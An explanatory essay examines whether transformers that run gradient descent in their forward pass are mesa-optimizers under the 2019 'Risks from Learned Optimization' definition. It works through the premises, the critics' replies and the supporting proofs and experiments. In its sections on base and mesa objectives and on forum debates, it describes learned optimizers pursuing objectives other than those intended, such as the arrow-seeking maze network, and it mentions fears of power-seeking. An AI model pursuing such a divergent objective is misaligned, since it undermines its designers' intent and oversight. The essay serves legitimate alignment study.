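# The Parity Argument: If Training by Gradient Descent Is an Optimizer, Is In-Context Gradient Descent a Mesa-Optimizer?

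## What do base optimizer, mesa-optimizer and in-context learning mean?

The parity argument belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment researchers usually class gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, as an optimizer. Some small networks, once trained, carry out what looks like gradient descent of their own while they process an input. The parity argument says that if gradient descent is an optimizer when it trains a network, it is also an optimizer when it runs inside one. Such a network would then be a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that itself optimizes. Alignment researchers care about the label because a mesa-optimizer might have a different objective from the one its designers trained it on.

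### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start out more or less random, so the network's outputs are useless at first. To improve them, developers need a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network fits its data. In *Stochastic gradient descent*, a handout for a deep learning course, Fleuret writes the loss as a sum over the training examples, where each term measures how far the network's output is from the right answer.

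The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = w − η × (gradient of the loss at w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that controls the length of the step.

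For a simple example of gradient descent, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. The only training example has input 2 and right answer 6, and the loss is the squared error. At w = 1 the model outputs 2, so the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps get shorter as w nears 3, where both loss and gradient are zero. A learning rate of 0.3 would be too high, because the first step would take w past 3 to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36.

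Fleuret's sample program for a real network does the same thing in a loop. It computes the outputs, the loss and the gradient, then subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from every parameter.

Computing the full gradient requires a pass over every training example, so each step takes more computation as the dataset grows. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and uses that estimate to take a step. The steps are noisier but need far less computation, and developers train nearly all large networks with some variant of SGD.

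### Learning from the prompt

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with its weights fixed. Training alternates forward passes with changes to the weights. In ordinary use, the network runs forward passes without changing the weights.

Language models do something that at least resembles learning even after training ends. If you give one a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 6 and 4 with 12, then ask what goes with 5, it will probably answer 15, though nobody trained it on this particular rule. In-context learning is this kind of improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged.

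"In-context learning" refers to an effect, whatever mechanism produces it. "In-context gradient descent" is a much narrower term for a computation inside the forward pass that has the same effect as one or more gradient steps on a loss built from the prompt's examples. In the case of the number pairs, the network's temporary internal values would have to match the results of the arithmetic above, as if a small model inside the network had moved its own w a step towards 3.

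### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

The parity argument takes its definition of an optimizer from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the term "mesa-optimization". The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what training has shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, and the definition is meant to settle whether it also has a goal. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that "score high according to some objective function", where the function is "explicitly represented within the system".

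A car's route planner meets all of these requirements. It searches a space of possibilities, the routes between two addresses, for fast ones, using travel time as its scoring function. The search is internal because the planner does it when the driver asks, rather than relying on a search its programmer did years earlier. The scoring function is explicitly represented because the travel-time calculation is in the code, where an engineer could find it and replace it with fuel consumption.

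Most of the later dispute is about two of the requirements. The search criterion requires an optimizer to look through a space of possibilities for those that score high. The explicit-objective criterion requires the system to represent the scoring function internally. A system can meet one without the other. For example, a dashboard that computes the travel time of the route a driver has chosen represents the objective but doesn't search. A printed table of the fastest route between every pair of towns meets neither criterion, even though its routes are as fast as any a search would find.

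Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms, and so gradient descent, as optimizers "because they search through a space of possible parameters" and improve those parameters with respect to some objective. They also count planning algorithms, which search through possible plans and pick those that do well. But this is a one-sentence illustration with no supporting argument, and its wording is inconsistent, since it describes planners as picking plans but learning algorithms as improving parameters. The requirement of an explicit objective is less of a problem here, because in ordinary training the loss is written in the program.

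### Why a bottle cap does not count

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Similarly, they argue that training has optimized image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers in general don't optimize anything themselves.

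They took the bottle cap example from Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski, a fellow alignment researcher. Filan uses it to argue against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower without the system. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes for Filan's bank balance, because Filan would earn much less without a working liver. Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply by reading a program's source code before running it, but admitted to not having one.

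The post's one positive example is gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign flipped so that it raises a score. Filan counts it as an optimization algorithm because each iteration improves the objective a bit. This reason differs from the 2019 paper's because it is based on steady improvement, not search. As the learning rate of 0.3 showed, steady improvement depends on the steps being short enough.

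Evan Hubinger explained in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, why internal structure matters even though behaviour is much easier to observe. Two networks can produce the same results throughout training, one by pursuing an objective and the other by using rules of thumb it has accumulated. Their behaviour during training is then not enough to tell them apart, but they may act very differently in a situation that training never covered.

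Looking inside a system to find its objective is also difficult. In the same AXRP conversation, Filan described a maze program by an incompetent programmer. A variable with "utility" in its name holds a function that favours the longest path, but a routine with "maximizer" in its name minimizes that function, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's objective is the negative of the function labelled "utility". The objective depends on how the program uses the function, so an inspector who could read only the labels would get it backwards. Trained networks don't have such labels. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer and that researchers can see little of what goes on inside neural networks, so it would be hard to establish whether any given model qualifies.

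### Base, mesa and meta

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. The base optimizer is conventionally some form of gradient descent. They warn that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network as a whole, insofar as it implements an optimization process, and not to a small agent inside it.

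The base objective is the criterion that the base optimizer uses to select between possible systems, such as the loss. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer uses to select between possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that performed well on the training data. On AXRP, Hubinger illustrated the gap between them with a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Reaching the exit and reaching the arrow earn the same reward. If someone then builds larger mazes and puts the arrow in the middle, a network that has learned to seek arrows will navigate skillfully to the arrow instead of the exit. The 2019 paper calls the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem.

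Hubinger and colleagues named mesa-optimization as the opposite of the older idea of meta-optimization, translating *meta* as Greek for "above" and *mesa* as Greek for "below". A meta-optimizer works one level above the base optimizer, and its task is to produce something that is good at optimizing, as when researchers train one system to tune the gradient descent that will train another. In mesa-optimization, the task is something other than optimization, such as solving mazes, playing chess or predicting text, and training can produce a network that optimizes internally because doing so helps with that task.

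In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Researchers in meta-learning train systems to be good at learning, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that one way to do this is to exploit mesa-optimization. They cite RL², by Duan and colleagues, and a similar system by Wang and colleagues. Both are trained on many different environments, and the finished network learns how each new environment works without retraining. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought this research came closer than any other to producing mesa-optimizers. It is also the closest example in their paper to in-context learning. But the evidence was behavioural. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a network that copes with such varied environments must be running a learning procedure inside, which isn't enough to show mesa-optimization by Hubinger and colleagues' standard. Hubinger said on AXRP that the definition depends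 on whether the network is really doing a search, and that nobody could look inside and check.

### Gradient descent in the rest of the paper

In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues return to gradient descent when they ask which algorithms training can find. They group it with genetic algorithms as "local search". They call the whole class "local optimization processes", and their glossary defines a member of it as an optimizer that uses "local hill-climbing as its means of search". This is the closest they come to explaining what the search in gradient descent consists of. Each parameter changes to improve the base objective locally, given the current values of the others. They argue that training will therefore reach a mesa-optimizer only if a path of more or less continual improvement leads there, which is a real obstacle if a partial optimization algorithm is no better than none.

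They also propose a way to measure optimization: count how many times the optimizer cuts the space of possibilities in half. Each halving is one bit. They use this to explain why training might favour a mesa-optimizer at all. Say that training supplies P bits in total, that the network will face N kinds of situation which each need a separate policy, and that the network can apply x bits of its own at run time, at a cost of f(x) training bits to build that ability. Each situation then receives

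(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. To put invented numbers on it, let P be 1,000 and let 20 bits of run-time optimization cost 500 to build. With 10 kinds of situation, the network does better without the ability (100 bits against 70). With 100 kinds it does better with it (25 against 10). Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One of them matters here. They take the bits supplied by training to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, but they don't show how a gradient step halves anything.

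The passage in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper that bears most directly on the parity argument is a footnote about networks that optimize. One example is Universal Planning Networks, a design by Srinivas and colleagues that runs SGD as part of the network's own computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as "a learned system that performs optimization", but note that its designers built the optimization in. They then cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms through training. They suggest that a similar system could therefore be learned in its entirety, "including the internal optimization steps". A footnote is thin evidence of a considered view, and this one is mainly about what is possible, but it shows that they were already willing to describe gradient descent inside a network as optimization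 and to imagine training putting it there.

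## How does the parity argument run?

Three years after Hubinger and colleagues' footnote, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) reported in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that some small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had learned to run gradient descent internally. They trained the transformers on simple regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number from examples in its prompt. They wrote that the trained networks "become mesa-optimizers i.e. learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". By writing "i.e.", they treat the two descriptions as equivalent, and the parity argument is one way to justify that.

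### The argument in steps

1. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in the same sense as the base optimizer that produced it.
2. Whether a process is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on who wrote the algorithm or where it runs.
3. SGD on a loss is an optimizer.
4. Some trained transformers run gradient descent on a loss during their forward pass.
5. Therefore, those transformers are mesa-optimizers.

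The one-parameter example, in which gradient descent moved w from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.28, shows why this is tempting. Suppose a user gives a trained transformer the same pair, 2 and 6, and asks what goes with 5. If an internal value starts at 1 and moves to 1.8, and the network multiplies this by 5, it outputs 9. A second step would bring the internal value to 2.28 and the output to 11.4, which is closer to the correct 15. The internal value disappears after the forward pass, but someone who saw only the arithmetic couldn't tell whether it came from a training program or a forward pass. By premise 2, the difference in location doesn't matter, so if one calculation makes its system an optimizer, the other does too.

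Premises 3 and 4 do not quite match, because SGD uses random batches whereas in-context gradient descent can use every example in the prompt. This is easy to repair, since SGD with a batch as large as the dataset is just gradient descent, and it would be odd to think that SGD is an optimizer only because it samples randomly.

Premise 2 is about optimizers in general, but whether an optimizer is a *mesa*-optimizer does depend on its origin. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights by hand for a single layer of a simplified transformer so that the layer changes its data exactly as a gradient step on a regression loss would. In some of their experiments, training produced matching weights. A hand-built network and a trained network with the same weights do the same calculations, so either both are optimizers or neither is. But only the trained network could be a mesa-optimizer, because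 no base optimizer produced the hand-built one.

### What supports each premise

Premise 1 is about how Hubinger and colleagues use their terms. They define "optimizer" once and apply the definition at both levels. Someone could instead define "base optimizer" as whatever produces the model and require only mesa-optimizers to search. That would be a legitimate definition, but the dispute is about what follows from the 2019 one.

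Premise 2 also rests mostly on textual evidence. The bottle cap example shows that Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its effects, and on AXRP Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic". They don't explicitly say that an optimization algorithm still counts as one when it runs inside a network, but they describe Universal Planning Networks, with their built-in SGD, as performing optimization, which would make little sense if the algorithm's location mattered.

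Premise 3 is harder to classify. It is clearly true as a report of what Hubinger and colleagues believe. They list learning algorithms among their examples of optimizers, and Hubinger gave gradient descent as an example again on AXRP in 2021, so the list was probably not a slip. As a claim about gradient descent itself, premise 3 is conceptual, and the list doesn't prove it. If a biologist defined fish as animals with gills and then listed whales as fish, readers would have to reject either the definition or the list. Whether gradient descent meets the 2019 definition depends on what it means to search a space of possibilities, which Hubinger and colleagues don't spell out.

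If premise 3 only reports what Hubinger and colleagues believe about SGD, the argument shows that they should call these transformers mesa-optimizers to be consistent. To show that the transformers are mesa-optimizers under the definition, someone has to show that gradient descent meets that definition.

Premise 4 is empirical. The hand-built layer shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training tends to find them. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* addresses this for linear transformers, a simplified type, trained on random linear regression problems. It proves that, for a single attention layer, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. This doesn't guarantee that training will reach those weights, so experiments like those of von Oswald and colleagues are still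 needed. In their experiments, transformers whose trained weights didn't match the hand-built ones still closely resembled models learned by gradient descent.

"Preconditioned" means that the network multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, which lets it move further in some directions than others. Adam, a popular method for training large networks, also rescales the gradient, so if preconditioning didn't fit premise 3, a lot of ordinary training wouldn't fit it either.

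A conceptual question remains inside premise 4, about what it takes to *run* gradient descent. In the one-parameter example, the whole update simplifies to

new w = 0.6w + 1.2

A program that only multiplied by 0.6 and added 1.2 would also go from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28, with no loss or gradient in its code. Under Premise 2, whether something is an optimizer depends on its algorithm, so the argument needs more than matching results. Matching weights are better evidence than matching predictions because they reveal something about the internal computation. But even if the weights match, it remains open whether an update rule with one loss built into it is the same algorithm developers use for training.

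### The argument as a reductio

The argument can also be made as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an unacceptable consequence. This form doesn't need a definition of an optimizer.

Suppose someone proposes a test for being an optimizer that depends only on features shared by in-context gradient descent and SGD. If in-context gradient descent fails the test, SGD fails too. But SGD is the standard example of a base optimizer, and if it isn't an optimizer, training has no base optimizer to produce a mesa-optimizer. So the test can't be the one that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

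For example, a test that requires an optimizer to plan ahead would exclude in-context gradient descent, but it would also exclude SGD, which uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. A supporter of the test would have to say that the procedure that trained every large language model isn't an optimizer.

The reductio doesn't work against a test that treats the two processes differently. One such test requires an optimizer to make lasting changes to a network's weights. SGD meets this requirement, but in-context gradient descent doesn't, because it happens within a forward pass, which leaves the weights unchanged. A supporter of the parity argument then needs another reply, and has a good one here, because Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers, and a route planner makes no lasting changes to anything. Other differences between the two processes may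 be harder to dismiss.

The reductio puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude the inner process. They have to name a difference between it and SGD and explain why that difference matters. But the reductio only rules out tests for what counts as an optimizer. It can't show that a process that passes every test is an optimizer, and it assumes that SGD is one.

### How a critic can accept the symmetry

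Without premise 3, the argument shows only that either SGD and in-context gradient descent are both optimizers or neither is. This follows from premise 2, which works in both directions. If the same algorithm runs in both places, the inner process is an optimizer if and only if the outer one is.

The search criterion gives a critic a reason to say that training by gradient descent isn't an optimizer either. When w moved from 1 to 1.8, the calculation used the slope of the loss at 1, not the loss at 1.8 or at any other candidate value. (The example gave the loss at 1.8, which was 5.76, only to show that the step had helped.) If searching means scoring several candidates and preferring those that score well, then a gradient step doesn't search, whether in training or in a forward pass. The critic can therefore accept every step of the reductio except the last, which rejects this conclusion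 about training as absurd.

A critic who denies that SGD is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition has to say that they misapplied it to one of their main examples, and that "base optimizer" is a misleading name for SGD. This is awkward, but it doesn't conflict with any fact about how training works. Programmers call SGD an optimizer, meaning roughly that it is a procedure for lowering a loss, and the critic can keep using the word that way while denying that SGD meets the stricter definition. Since Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that their definition is precise, it wouldn't be very surprising if one of their examples didn't fit.

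A supporter could respond by adopting the programmers' looser sense of "optimizer". Premise 3 is then obviously true, and the conclusion follows if the other premises hold. But premise 1 requires the same sense at both levels, so "mesa-optimizer" now means only a trained model that lowers some loss as it runs. The conclusion is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and it gives no new reason to worry to someone who was worried about mesa-optimizers because they imagined a network weighing up plans.

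### The argument in use

People who use the parity argument rarely state all of its premises. For example, in a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, one commenter called the results of von Oswald and colleagues' paper strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another granted that the networks contain an optimization process, but argued that much of the concern about optimizers, such as the fear that they will seek power, depends on what they optimize for. This commenter said the concern applies to "consequentialist" objectives, which score outputs by their effects in the real world. The transformers in the paper only fit a model to the numbers in their prompt.

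The reply was that the 2019 definition has no such requirement, and that if only power-seeking consequentialists counted as optimizers, the outer loop of gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't count either. This reductio works against that requirement because SGD has no model of the world and doesn't seek power.

It is less clear that anyone had proposed that test. The second commenter had already granted that the inner process was optimization, and added that the worry had always been about consequentialist optimizers, which concerns danger rather than the definition. Both commenters also assumed that the outer loop is an optimizer, so the reply does not answer a critic who denies this.

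A later LessWrong exchange applied the same kind of reasoning to GPT-4's behavior when prompted, rather than to in-context gradient descent. One side argued that GPT-4 already counts as a mesa-optimizer because it will optimize more or less whatever a prompt tells it to. The other side read the 2019 definition as covering only systems that consistently pursue one fixed objective, which GPT-4 doesn't do.

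A commenter answered that, on this reading, gradient descent wouldn't count as an optimizer either, since it has no fixed objective and only lowers whatever function a programmer supplies. Yet Hubinger and colleagues must count it as an optimizer, the commenter argued, because otherwise the optimizers it produces wouldn't be mesa-optimizers. The commenter added that GPT-4's ability to do things other than optimize shouldn't disqualify it, since humans don't optimize all the time either. The other side replied that the loss stays fixed within any one training run, so the base optimizer is gradient descent together with a particular loss.

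The method of testing a proposed requirement by checking whether SGD meets it also applies to in-context gradient descent. The commenter's point doesn't use premise 4, however, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4 running gradient descent. It requires only that neither GPT-4 nor gradient descent has one objective built in. The comparison removes a reason to deny that GPT-4 is an optimizer, but gives no reason to believe that it is one. The case for the small transformers is stronger in this respect. If they really run the same algorithm as training, they share any feature of that algorithm that makes SGD an optimizer.

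The fixed-objective test is also a weaker objection to calling these transformers mesa-optimizers than to calling GPT-4 one. If the prompt contains the pair 2 and 6, the loss is (2w − 6)², which is lowest at w = 3. If the pair is 2 and 8, the loss is (2w − 8)², which is lowest at w = 4. These losses count as one objective if "objective" means the rule "make the squared error small", and as two if it means the particular function that the rule produces. Training is ambiguous in the same way, because a new dataset gives a new loss function even when the formula stays the same. The test therefore doesn't distinguish in-context gradient descent from training on either meaning.

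### Where to resist

Someone who doesn't want to call these networks mesa-optimizers, or who doubts that the label tells us much about real AI systems, can object to the argument at several points.

- Deny that gradient descent searches. This rejects premise 3 and leaves the symmetry alone, so SGD loses its status along with the inner process. It is the only one of these replies that requires the critic to disagree with Hubinger and colleagues about training itself.
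- Deny that the two processes are the same. A critic who takes this line can still say that SGD is an optimizer. The critic needs a difference in the algorithm, since premise 2 makes differences of location irrelevant. One candidate is that a training program can take a new loss and work out its gradient, while a small transformer may have the update for a single loss built into its weights.
- Deny that language models do it. The argument might be sound for small transformers trained on regression and still not apply to the systems that people use. Blaine, in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, takes this position. Blaine accepts that gradient descent among the temporary internal values of a GPT model would clearly be mesa-optimization, but finds no convincing evidence that it happens. Blaine asks which models GPT is supposed to be training and on which losses,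 whether it does so for every prompt, and how it determines the loss from a prompt in natural language. In a regression task the prompt is a list of numbers with right answers, so there is an obvious error to reduce. It is much less obvious what the loss would be when someone asks for a poem.

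## How can a transformer run gradient descent while reading its prompt?

Premise 4 of the parity argument is that some trained transformers run gradient descent during a forward pass, even though gradient descent changes weights and a forward pass does not. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* explains how this can work. For a linear model, changing the weights has the same effect on the errors as changing the data, and a transformer changes its internal copy of the data as it runs.

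### A gradient step as a change to the data

A linear model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to get a prediction. If the input and the output are single numbers, W is a single weight, w. For N examples, each with an input x_i and a right answer (or target) y_i, the loss is half the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

The half is there only to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

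ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (Wx_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

so each example contributes its error times its input.

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, followed by the query x = 3, for which the answer should be 6. A linear model predicts y as wx, with w starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. It first predicts 0 for every x, so its errors on the examples are −2 and −4 and the loss is (4 + 16)/4 = 5. The gradient is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so one step of gradient descent raises w to 0.5. The prediction at x = 3 rises from 0 to 1.5, and the loss falls to (2.25 + 9)/4 = 2.8125.

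After the step, the error on each example is (W + ΔW)x_i − y_i. This equals Wx_i − (y_i − ΔWx_i), the error the old model would make if the target were lower by ΔWx_i. So raising w from 0 to 0.5 gives the same errors as leaving w at 0 and lowering the targets from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, which is what remains to be learned after the step. Either way, the errors are −1.5 and −3, and the loss is 2.8125.

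### An attention layer that makes the same change

A transformer turns its prompt into a series of tokens, each a list of numbers that the layers can modify. An attention layer updates each token using the others. It multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by each example's key to get a score for each example. It then adds up the examples' values, weighted by their scores, multiplies the total by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the token. Standard attention also puts the scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax.

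In the construction, each example is one token, (x, y). The test token is (3, 0), with a zero where the answer should go. The hand-built matrices work as follows:

- The query and key matrices keep x and erase y, so the score between two tokens is the product of their inputs.
- The value matrix computes wx − y, which is the example's error at the starting weight. With w = 0 this is just −y.
- The fourth matrix multiplies by η/N, here 0.1/2 = 0.05.

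For the test token, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is −30, and multiplying by 0.05 gives −1.5, which the layer adds to the zero. A sign flip at the output turns this into a prediction of 1.5. On one line, the calculation is

(0.1/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 1.5

which matches the prediction of the model trained for one step. The same layer also lowers the two targets to 1.5 and 3, just as the rewritten gradient step requires.

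The layer never computes the loss, so the numbers 5 and 2.8125 don't appear in its arithmetic, though it may still represent the loss in some other way. The updated weight is also hard to locate. In the earlier illustration of the parity argument, a hypothetical internal value held w and changed with each step. An attention layer that computes its scores first never produces the updated weight, 0.5. If it first adds up the products of targets and inputs, 0.5 does appear, and the prediction is the same.

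The construction assumes that the layer has no softmax, that each example's input and target share a token, and that the layer ignores the test token when it computes keys and values. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a version of this construction and warns that practical transformers violate such assumptions, so the construction shouldn't be read as an explanation of how they learn in context.

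### What training finds in a single layer

To see whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on a stream of small regression problems. For each problem, they drew a random linear rule, called the teacher, and used it to generate ten examples and a test question. Each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and each output was a single number with no added noise. No problem was repeated. The training loss was the squared error on the test question, so training didn't explicitly require the layer to use gradient descent.

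On 10,000 validation problems, with five random seeds, the trained layer had the same loss as a hand-built one whose learning rate had been tuned on 10,000 problems. The two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the linear models implied by those predictions.

Two different algorithms could still give the same predictions, so the experimenters ran further tests. Only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, and scaling one product up while scaling another down to match leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones. The averaged layer did as well as either, which would be surprising if the two worked in different ways. They then gave both layers larger inputs and steeper target functions than in training, and both got worse by the same amount. They also applied each layer repeatedly, though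 it had been trained for a single use. Both quickly diverged, but when they shrank each update to three quarters of its size, both layers lowered the loss steadily for 50 rounds. The shared failures are evidence that the trained layer had not found a better method than a gradient step, because such a method would not be expected to fail in the same places.

The result depends on the training data. A layer trained repeatedly on a fixed set of only 128 problems didn't match gradient descent, and the match became nearly perfect only with a few thousand problems. With some random seeds, training made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. Adding a second attention head, which is a second set of matrices working in parallel, removed these plateaus.

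A single step from zero is a very simple calculation, which is one reason for caution. It multiplies each target by the similarity between its input and the test input, then adds up the results. This is a form of kernel smoothing, which predicts from similar past cases and needs no notion of a gradient. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer, but argues that the smoothing description is too limited for deeper networks, where each layer works on the errors left by the last. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a broad account of deep learning theory, says of the gradient descent results that the model may learn "an optimizer, not only an estimator", though "estimator" describes the one-layer case at least as well.

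### Why one step is the best that one layer can do

There is a mathematical reason why the trained layer matches the gradient step. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved that when a single linear attention layer is trained on noisy linear problems with normally distributed inputs, the weights that minimize the loss carry out exactly one gradient step from zero. They also derived the learning rate of that step.

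The proof uses the fact that the best possible predictor for these problems is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs. A linear attention layer can only multiply and add the numbers in its prompt, and it can't do that enough times to compute an inverse. Of the predictions the layer can compute, the gradient step is the closest on average to ridge regression's.

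If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum becomes a preconditioned gradient step, consistent with the earlier result. Changing the targets has less effect. Mahankali and colleagues found that even when a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, produces the targets, the best layer still takes a gradient step on a *linear* regression loss. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the targets. The loss being lowered inside the network therefore may not be the one that suits the task. The finding that training produces gradient descent is also less impressive, because a layer this limited can compute little else.

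Mahankali and colleagues credit independent work by Zhang and colleagues in 2023 with proving that training reaches the best weights for one linear layer. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The layer's setup can still affect how training proceeds. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which merging the key and query matrices, rather than training them separately, markedly changed the learning trajectory.

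### Deeper networks correct for curvature

Stacking copies of the hand-built layer gives more gradient steps, because each layer works on the targets that the previous one has lowered. In the example with two data points, the tokens change like this:

| Token | x | y at the start | y after layer 1 | y after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Second example | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
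| Test | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.625 |

With the sign flipped, the prediction after two layers is 2.625. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result, since its second step takes w from 0.5 to 0.875, and 0.875 × 3 = 2.625.

Trained networks with several layers do better than plain gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a network that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two steps of plain gradient descent. The experimenters reproduced its behaviour by adding one operation to gradient descent, a variant they called GD++. At each step, GD++ also multiplies every input by (I − γXXᵀ), where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, X contains all the inputs in the prompt and γ is a single adjustable number.

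This operation corrects for curvature. A loss is often much steeper in some directions than in others, and a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction makes progress slow in the shallow ones. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how severe the problem is. GD++ shrinks the inputs along the steep directions, so that a curvature of λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². For prompts with 25 examples, the experimenters measured curvatures between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 problems, and found a γ of about 0.099 in the trained weights. With these numbers, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature falls from about 80 to about 16.

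A five-layer network with separate weights in each layer also matched GD++ almost perfectly after the experimenters tuned a learning rate and a γ for every layer. But this time, averaging its weights with the hand-built ones made the loss worse. The experimenters attributed this to their simple correction for scaling. They may be right, but the evidence for deeper networks still depends more on behaviour than the evidence for a single layer does.

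They also tried a nonlinear task, predicting points on a sine wave, with a small ordinary neural network in front of the attention layer. The combination behaved almost exactly like a network that transforms its inputs and then updates only its last layer, with one gradient step. So the model that gradient descent fits inside a transformer can be nonlinear in the original inputs, as long as it is linear in the transformed ones.

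### From regression problems to sequences

In these experiments, training explicitly rewarded the network for solving regression problems from examples. Language models instead learn to predict the next token in a sequence. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel et al., 2023) tests whether gradient descent also emerges from that kind of training. It uses artificial sequences in which each item is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each item is the previous one multiplied by a random matrix, plus a little noise. Every sequence has its own matrix, so the network can't memorise the matrices and has to work out each one from the sequence so far.

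A single linear layer trained on this task implemented, almost exactly, one gradient step on the squared error of a linear model that predicts each item from the one before. A six-layer linear network was harder to explain. Its trained weights were so structured that a formula with 16 numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, reproduced the network almost perfectly. But the researchers found the formula difficult to interpret and couldn't connect it exactly to their theory, so they trained probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal values. Probes on deeper layers more accurately estimated both the next item in the sequence and the current item after a correction for curvature. The researchers concluded that the network reduces the loss and improves the condition number at the same time.

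They also trained standard transformers with softmax and up to seven layers. These receive the sequence one item per token, whereas the construction needs an input and its target in the same token. During training, the first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current token, giving later layers input-target pairs to learn from. The 2022 paper had already reported such copying in a two-layer network, whose loss matched one gradient step instead of two because the first layer was used for copying.

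From the second layer on, the softmax made surprisingly little difference. When each item was a long enough list of numbers, the researchers could replace one of these layers with a linear imitation and barely change the loss. As the sequence got longer, the errors of the three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell in nearly the same way as the errors of three and seven steps of the researchers' theoretical algorithm, which they had tuned to perform well, not to imitate the transformers. This is good evidence that the networks do something like that algorithm, though matching weights would be stronger evidence.

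von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a "mesa-optimizer" to emphasise that training produced it, and they present their networks as a toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had described. They don't test whether the procedure meets the 2019 definition.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) works out when training on sequences leads to this result. It analyses a single linear layer trained by gradient flow, with no noise, starting from weights with a convenient diagonal structure. If the numbers in the first item of each sequence are independent and average zero, the layer converges to one gradient step. If the first item is always a list of ones, the layer converges to a plain gradient step only if the researchers block some of the weight changes during training. Simulations suggest that without this blocking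 it learns a preconditioned step.

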